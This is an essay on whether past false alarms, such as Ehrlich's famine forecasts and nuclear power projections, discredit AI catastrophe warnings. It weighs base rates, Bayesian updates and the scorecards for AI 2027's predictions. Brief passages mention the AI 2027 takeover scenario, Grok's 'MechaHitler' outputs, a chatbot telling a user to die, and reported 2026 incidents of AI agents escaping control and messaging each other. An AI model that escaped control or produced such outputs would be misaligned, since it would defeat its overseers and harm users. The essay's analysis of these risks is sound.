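Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Yudkowsky had just written in *Time* that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Ehrlich had once said that "the end will come" within 15 years, and Yudkowsky had said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Pessimists Archive calls both men fatalists who have too much reputation at stake to question their positions. It asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and predicts that he never will.

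The request for a date is fair. Yudkowsky's kindergarten remark roughly implies one, since a child conceived in 2022 will start kindergarten in about 2028. But his main forecast applies only if somebody builds a superhuman AI, so the time should be counted from then. If such systems had been in wide use for ten years and people were still in charge, he would clearly have been wrong. The condition also separates him from Ehrlich, who wrote that no crash programme could prevent the famines. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track sales of AI chips and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, which would be pointless if he thought disaster was certain.

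Pessimists Archive makes a stronger case when it describes the harm a false alarm can do. It links Ehrlich's ideas to forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, although his influence on either is uncertain. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and Pessimists Archive argues that a pause would kill people whom new drugs could have saved.

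If a six-month pause in AI development delayed drugs that would save 100,000 lives a year, 50,000 people would die as a result. Someone who thought the pause would lower the chance of human extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would still favour it, because that reduction, applied to 8 billion people, equals 80,000 lives saved on average. This argument repeats Ehrlich's version of Pascal's wager, in which the stakes are so high that even a forecast that is probably wrong can justify action. It has the same weakness, because nobody can estimate such a small change in risk, and a pause might even raise the risk by letting less careful developers catch up.

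James Pethokoukis, who favours rapid technical progress, worries more about influence. In *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, published in Faster, Please! after Ehrlich's death, he imagines Yudkowsky talking to 10 or 15 million television viewers once or twice a year for a decade, much as Ehrlich did on *The Tonight Show*. Pethokoukis isn't sure that this would change public opinion, but he says it would worry people like him. A forecaster can reach millions of people whether or not his forecasts are good.

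### A long list of alarms

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, places the fear of AI at the end of a series of alarms that began with the First World War. A British prime minister warned the next war would wipe out European civilisation. H. G. Wells thought "the end of everything we call life" was near, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Fears about Japan, China and terrorism followed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

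Some entries on Mueller's list are less clearly wrong than others. The next war the prime minister warned about did come, and it killed tens of millions of people, though European civilisation survived. Mueller also approves of a *New York Times* editorial which argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". That argument partly supports the alarmists, because people rarely decide to restrain something that doesn't alarm them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) credits the fear of modern weapons after 1918 with helping to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships.

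Palladium also has evidence against the idea that people always fear new technology. Pessimists Archive attributes the fear of AI to millions of years of evolution that led people to see doom where there is none. But Palladium finds no popular belief in a technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, or even after the 1860s, when trains and electric lights were changing everyday life. Some intellectuals worried then that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Palladium concludes that the demand for such apocalypses is much greater than the supply, but accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

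### Design documents

Recht mainly criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the systems then kill almost everyone.

Recht compares this to World3, which in his view made Ehrlich's rough calculations look scientifically rigorous. The comparison is a little unfair to the MIT team, because the date for Ehrlich's famines has passed, while World3's decline is not yet due. But *AI 2027* and *The Limits to Growth* each tell a detailed story that many readers take as a prediction, though its authors can say it was only one possibility. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have said that their scenario moved faster than their median expectation.

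Recht's more original claim is that stories like *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". He thinks the writers collect what engineers, executives and investors say they will build. Companies then spend enormous sums building it, so a successful prediction shows mainly that a company met its target.

The nuclear record partly supports him, because the official forecasts of the 1970s also added up the plans of utilities and governments. But those forecasts were far too high, even though the planners controlled budgets and power stations. Plans can easily fail, so a company that meets its target still shows that cost and technical difficulty did not stop it.

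The argument also covers only part of *AI 2027*. OpenAI plans to build more capable systems, but it doesn't plan for them to kill people. Recht claims that the companies want a "machine god" that will either kill people or make them pets, but he offers no evidence that they want either result. Kokotajlo used to work for OpenAI and left in 2024 as a critic of the company. The forecast of disaster comes from his group's views about how such systems would behave, and a company's targets don't show whether those views are correct.

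### Too cheap to meter, again

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has applied Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter" to AI. *Sam Altman face un anunț bizar despre coabitarea dintre AI și oameni*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that he told a BlackRock summit that people would one day buy intelligence from his company on a meter, like water or electricity. He added, without explaining how this fit with metered sales, that it was important to make AI too cheap to meter. He admitted that the phrase had not quite worked out for the energy industry.

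Critics quoted in the report answered that AI companies are raising electricity prices. They also noted that OpenAI's finance chief had asked the federal government to guarantee investments in data centres, and that Altman expected the government to become AI's insurer of last resort. Reactor manufacturers had also wanted public protection against losses while promising cheap power. Gazetteer SF's *There's no free lunch* (2026) criticises AI leaders more generally for promising limitless abundance and forgetting that somebody has to pay for it.

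In *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026), the economist John Quiggin tries to work out how much growth investors are counting on. He starts from the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 on running its models for users. If a quarter of that paid for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, OpenAI used about 20 TWh, or 0.5% of American demand. He doubles this to cover the rest of the industry. At 15% growth a year, AI would need about 2% of American electricity in 2030, which he considers manageable.

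But Quiggin thinks the prices investors put on AI companies imply much more. A company worth a trillion dollars at 30 times its profits has to earn about $33 billion a year, which takes about $110 billion in revenue at a 30% margin. Adding the other AI companies, he concludes that spending would have to grow about fiftyfold. He estimates that the extra electricity needed would equal half of current American demand, and calls this "utterly impossible".

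The second calculation is weaker than the first. Fifty times OpenAI's use would be 25% of American electricity demand, and reaching 50% would require the whole industry to grow fiftyfold. Quiggin also assumes that each dollar of revenue will keep requiring the same amount of electricity, although elsewhere he supposes that efficiency might double every two years. If it did, each answer would need 1/32 as much electricity after ten years. The Sussex group similarly objected that World3 left out steady technical progress. Quiggin's belief that customers will not pay for so much AI is also a forecast, and forecasters badly underestimated AI revenue in 2025.

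Still, he has found the same weak point as in the nuclear forecasts, which depended at least as much on total demand as on reactors. A utility that builds power stations for data centres relies on a demand forecast that comes partly from the companies selling AI.

### What a false alarm proves

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to the argument that past false alarms show AI will be safe. His example, which he called the coffeepocalypse, was a social media thread arguing that people had once feared coffee, that it had turned out to be safe, and that AI would therefore be safe too. Alexander replied that one failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew. He is not neutral, since he later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

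Alexander tried to find a better argument behind the coffee story. Perhaps it reminds readers of many other panics, and so suggests that most warnings come to nothing. But people have also often worried too little, and he mentions tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Anyone who uses the general rule has to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander suspects that nobody has shown this, and that it may be impossible even in principle.

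The examples are also rarely a fair sample. If someone is looking for reasons why Russia will win a war, Russia's good tanks are almost no evidence that it will, because any large army is good at something. Likewise, a writer looking for false alarms will find some. Alexander applied the same test to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a warning against calling superhuman AI impossible, but he conceded that it is no better than the argument about coffee.

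Lists of false alarms also contain mistakes. Many include the global cooling scare of the 1970s, but *A Skeptic’s Response to Marc Defant’s Call for Us to Be Skeptical* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a review of papers from 1965 to 1979 in which those predicting warming outnumbered those predicting cooling by more than six to one.

Small changes to the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, can make a large difference to the estimate. Laplace's rule for estimating a chance from a short record is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divide the first by the second. If none of ten past alarms came true, the next has a 1 in 12 chance of coming true, or about 8%. If none of twenty did, the chance is 1 in 22, or about 5%. If we add tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, three alarms that did come true, to the first ten, it rises to 4 in 15,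 or about 27%. None of these is a serious estimate of the danger from AI, because the cases have so little in common.

### How far a warning should move us

The record can also affect how much weight we give to a warning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies will turn out to be disastrous, so that each has a 10% chance of disaster before we hear any warnings. If people warn about 80% of the disastrous ones and 40% of the safe ones, there will be 80 correct warnings and 360 false ones, and a technology that people warn about has an 80 in 440 chance of disaster, or about 18%. If they warn about 80% of both groups, there will be 80 correct warnings and 720 false ones, and the chance stays at 10%.

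| Alarms when the danger is real | Alarms when it is not | Chance of disaster after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 18% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | 5% |

All the percentages are invented, but they show how a bad record should affect our estimate. Someone who warns about everything belongs in the third row, and we should ignore him, which leaves our estimate at 10%, where it was before he spoke, and not at zero. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that because most predictions fail, a prediction of disaster should make us think disaster *less* likely. This is correct only in the last row, where people warn more often about safe technologies than dangerous ones, and nothing in the history of population or nuclear power suggests that they do.

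The poor record also belongs to people other than those now warning about AI. Ehrlich's failed famine forecasts are good evidence of how much to trust Ehrlich, but Hinton did not make them. A reader who thinks the two kinds of warning are alike in some way might move from the first row to the second. Tetlock's results would justify somewhat less trust in anyone who explains everything with one big idea, whichever side they are on.

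Even if we give a forecaster's opinion no weight, we still have to consider the evidence they report. Suppose we put the chance of a danger at 10%, and an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The chance rises to 25%, even if the person reporting the result has been wrong about everything else. The same applies to arguments. Pessimists Archive argues that chess is a poor guide to what AI can do in the world, because a computer can play itself millions of times under fixed rules. One of its readers replied that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but does not show that they will never master messier tasks. What happened to food supplies in the 1970s has no bearing on either argument.

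### Prices and remedies

The neo-Malthusians were wrong about metals largely because scarcity raised prices, which gave people a financial reason to find more metal or do without it. Nothing similar happens automatically with AI, because a system's price does not rise as it becomes more dangerous. Customers therefore can't learn of the danger from a rising price, and people who make the system safer don't profit from one.

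A cornucopian could reply that companies have other reasons to fix their products, since a business will not pay for an AI agent that deletes its files. This is true of faults that customers notice, but a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the developer, just as carbon dioxide harms people who never bought the coal. Protection from such a disaster is therefore closer to the goods that have no price, where Simon's case was weakest. The record on those goods is mixed. Governments removed lead from petrol and phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but they let Canada's cod stocks collapse.

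The ozone layer also shows why false alarms are hard to count, because a successful remedy can make a sound warning look like one. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people now cite the ozone layer and the Y2K bug as cases of experts panicking over nothing, when in both cases people did a lot of work to prevent the harm. Bernstein, writing about the environment, compares a warning to a fire alarm, which people pull to save the building, not to predict that it will burn. Even so, people should have some evidence of danger before they issue a warning.

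### Warnings from the people who build AI

Lovins was an environmentalist before he forecast the failure of nuclear power, but many of the people who warn about AI have worked on it. Hinton spent his career developing it, and Hubinger works for a company that sells it. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interests is less likely to be distorted.

Prospect objects to the assumption that the people who make the technology "surely" know best, and argues that optimists and pessimists inside the industry both advertise how powerful their product is. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten shared this suspicion. One proposed the rule that most threats turn out to be empty if the person describing them gains from being believed, and another thought that Silicon Valley wanted to be at the centre of the story. A warning could help a company attract money and attention, but this explanation works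 less well for Coxon, who resigned, and for Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely.

The atomic scientists may be a better comparison than Ehrlich, as one reader proposed. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists warned that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear weapons for only a few years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The arms race they feared happened, but the nuclear war that many of them feared has not. So they judged well what other countries could build and how soon, but that does not make them good judges of what governments would do with it.

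Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, observes that fear of climate change and fear of AI are held by two almost completely separate groups. He describes the first as coded left of centre in many societies and the second as right-libertarian. He does not try to explain the separation, but it fits quite well with the idea that people take up the alarm that suits their values. It counts against the idea that one pessimistic temperament produces every alarm, because we would then expect the same people to hold both fears.

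### Forecasts that nobody lives to confirm

Anyone alive to check the forecasts of human extinction will find that all of them have failed so far, whether the world was safe or merely lucky. Some people conclude that we can learn nothing from these failures.

Surviving a new technology is at most moderate evidence that it was never dangerous. Suppose that, of 1,000 civilisations, half face a technology with a 50% chance of destroying them and half face no such danger. Afterwards, 250 of the first group and all 500 of the second are left. A survivor who did not know which group she belonged to could lower her estimate of the chance that she had faced the danger from one in two to one in three. Philosophers disagree about whether to reason this way, because nobody in the destroyed civilisations is left to observe the outcome.

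The point also applies to very little of the record. Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths, not extinction, and billions of people would have survived to confirm it. Alexander makes the same observation about overpopulation and adds that mass deaths have occurred, for example in the Second World War and from AIDS. One of his readers replied that nobody had predicted these deaths early enough to count as a successful long-term forecast. Critics of AI warnings can therefore still cite failed forecasts of famine and resource shortages, though they should leave out forecasts of the end of the world.

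### Ten per cent

Mueller calls the AI alarmists "more cagey" than Morgenthau, who said that nothing could prevent nuclear war. Mueller jokes that if people are still here in ten years, anyone who gave AI a 10% chance of killing them can claim to have been 90% right.

Forecasts that give an event a low probability are hard to test by waiting. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening within ten years and another gives it 1%. If it doesn't happen, the first had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the second by only about 52 to 48.

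A larger collection of forecasts would be more informative. If people make twenty unrelated predictions of disaster at 10% each, about two should come true, and the chance that none does is 12%. With fifty predictions, that chance falls to about 0.5%. This method could test alarmists as a group, but most of the old warnings came without a probability. Mueller's examples were mostly stated as certainties, which makes them easier to refute.

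A forecaster who is unsure should still give a probability. Ehrlich's certainty did more damage than a stated 10% would have. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is very likely if anyone builds a superhuman AI, so a decade of safe superhuman AI would count heavily against him.

### Software and reactors

Nuclear forecasts failed partly because a reactor costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. A company can copy software for almost nothing. By Quiggin's count, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, and it can give all of them a better model without new construction. If the industry's electricity use doubled in five years while efficiency doubled every two, it could produce about 11 times as many answers after five years, an increase no utility could have matched with a reactor.

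But AI companies have to train and run this software in data centres, which need chips, land and power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded, predicts that growth in computing and research staff will slow, and moves its dates back to allow for this. Hospitals and law firms that buy the software also have to reorganise their work to use it. The nuclear comparison is therefore much more useful for forecasts of data centres and electricity demand than for forecasts of what models will be able to do.

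Faster change weakens the case against AI warnings in one respect. The predicted famine did not occur, because farmers had time to plant new varieties and birth rates had decades to fall. If AI systems improve greatly within two or three years, a government that needs five years to agree on a law will respond late, and late responses caused overshoot in World3.

### Early scores

AI forecasters also find out fairly quickly how they are doing. *AI 2027* gave numbers for 2025, and AI Futures Project graded them early in the following year:

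| Measure | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something predicted for 21 months after publication would take 32 months. The group averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given a higher figure, 75%. The group also disclosed an error in a graph it had published in 2025 on the length of programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. On that measure, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in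 a typical run of the group's model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph.

Even precise predictions can be hard to grade. The best score on the bug-fixing test, SWE-bench Verified, was 72% when *AI 2027* appeared, so a rise to 74.5% was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Futures Project called this surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the result "remarkably close" because it counted scores of 80% in August and 82% at the end of September. The scores probably differ because companies often publish a second, higher score for runs in which the model makes several attempts and a program picks the best.

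Other scores are mixed in much the same way:

- Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast in 2021, about the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges that a reader in 2025 could have taken it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. The judge was a co-author of his next forecast.
- *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay of 2024 that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall behind.
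- The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, made 69 one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025. By its own grading, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

A success rate of 48% is a poor measure of the State of AI Report's forecasting skill, because the forecasts did not include probabilities and nobody knows how difficult they were.

Experts outside these groups have more often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' average estimate was 8.6%, and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

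The errors go in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a joint analysis with AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a 2025 survey of AI forecasts. Respondents predicted a best score of 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of the year, but the actual best was 81%. However, they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

Some well-known sceptics have done worse. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would keep improving much. In 2022 the debate was partly about whether larger models would learn to add two trophies and one trophy, and the next generation did it easily. Alexander wrote the letter to attack Pinker, so it may not summarise Pinker's views fairly. The record supports Alexander's modest conclusion that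 nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability. Failed forecasts, whether the sceptics' or Ehrlich's, do not show whether AI is dangerous.

### Why capability is not harm

Nearly all the successful predictions are about capability, money or computing power. A forecast of disaster also depends on a claim about what very capable systems would do.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived. Her forecast of catastrophe is 10%. Ben agrees about the 40% but gives only a 1% chance to the second step, so his forecast is 0.4%. If rapid progress convinces both of them that superhuman AI is 80% likely, Ann's forecast rises to 20% and Ben's to 0.8%. Both forecasts have doubled, so Ann's is still 25 times Ben's. Testing AI systems on programming or mathematics can't settle the disagreement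 between Ann and Ben, because they disagree only about how likely superhuman AI is to cause a catastrophe.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to how much they worried about long-term catastrophe, so it could not settle whose long-term forecasts were right. Similarly, the tests of World3 against data from the years of growth could not show whether the decline it projected for later would happen.

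Evidence about the second step has to come from how AI systems behave. *AI 2027* made one prediction about this behaviour for 2025. The prediction was that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die, would occur only if users deliberately prompted them. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project lists this as a possible miss, since users had provoked only some of the behaviour. If it was a miss, the forecast was too optimistic.

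Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, which summarises a *New York Times* essay, describes more serious incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped control and exchanged messages with one another. These incidents are direct evidence about whether developers can control what they build, and should worry Ben more than any mathematics medal. But they were far from catastrophic, and someone who expected ordinary accidents from any new software might have predicted them too. If such incidents were twice as likely under Ann's view as under Ben's, they would justify the same modest update as the alarm that raised 10% to 18%.

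### Where the likeness holds

Promoters' forecasts are the clearest case. Altman expects cheap and plentiful intelligence, and he wants people to invest in it, as Strauss and Seaborg wanted people to build reactors. His forecast is value-linked, but that doesn't make it wrong, and the industry's revenue has so far beaten expectations. Still, capable AI guarantees neither abundance nor disaster. Reactors worked, and some have run for half a century, but they cost so much to build that electricity never became too cheap to meter. AI could be as capable as its makers promise and still be expensive, or it could make its owners rich without making much difference to anyone else.

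Newspapers also quote an unrepresentative sample of forecasters, as they did in 1968. Yudkowsky and Altman are well known partly because their forecasts are extreme, and a researcher who expects AI to be about as disruptive as the internet is unlikely to get a column in *Time*.

The other similarity is that forecasters have been slow to revise their views, though not all of them. Breakthrough Journal's *The Cruelty Is the Point* notes that in the week Ehrlich died, a journal published a paper he co-wrote arguing that the earth could sustain only 2.5 billion people. Breakthrough Journal's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* quotes the critic Frank Kermode's remark that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited". If Alexander's account is fair, Pinker was nearly as slow to accept that language models were improving.

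AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts much faster, and its members lengthened their timelines during 2025. In a reply to a reader, the group also conceded that *AI 2027* had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research, because a trial that found programmers worked more slowly with AI tools had not yet been published. The nuclear agencies also revised their numbers often, but nearly always downwards. One year of lengthening timelines is too little to show that AI Futures Project's forecasts are similarly biased. It would begin to suggest a bias if the group kept forecasting superhuman AI in two or three years throughout the next decade.

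The scorecard for the 2024 essay lists the evidence that would change each verdict, a safeguard Ehrlich never offered. Its verdicts are mostly about capability and competition between countries, and a similar list for catastrophe would be harder to write. It would require Yudkowsky to say what safe behaviour, over how many years, would make him less afraid, and Altman to say what kind of incident would make him stop.
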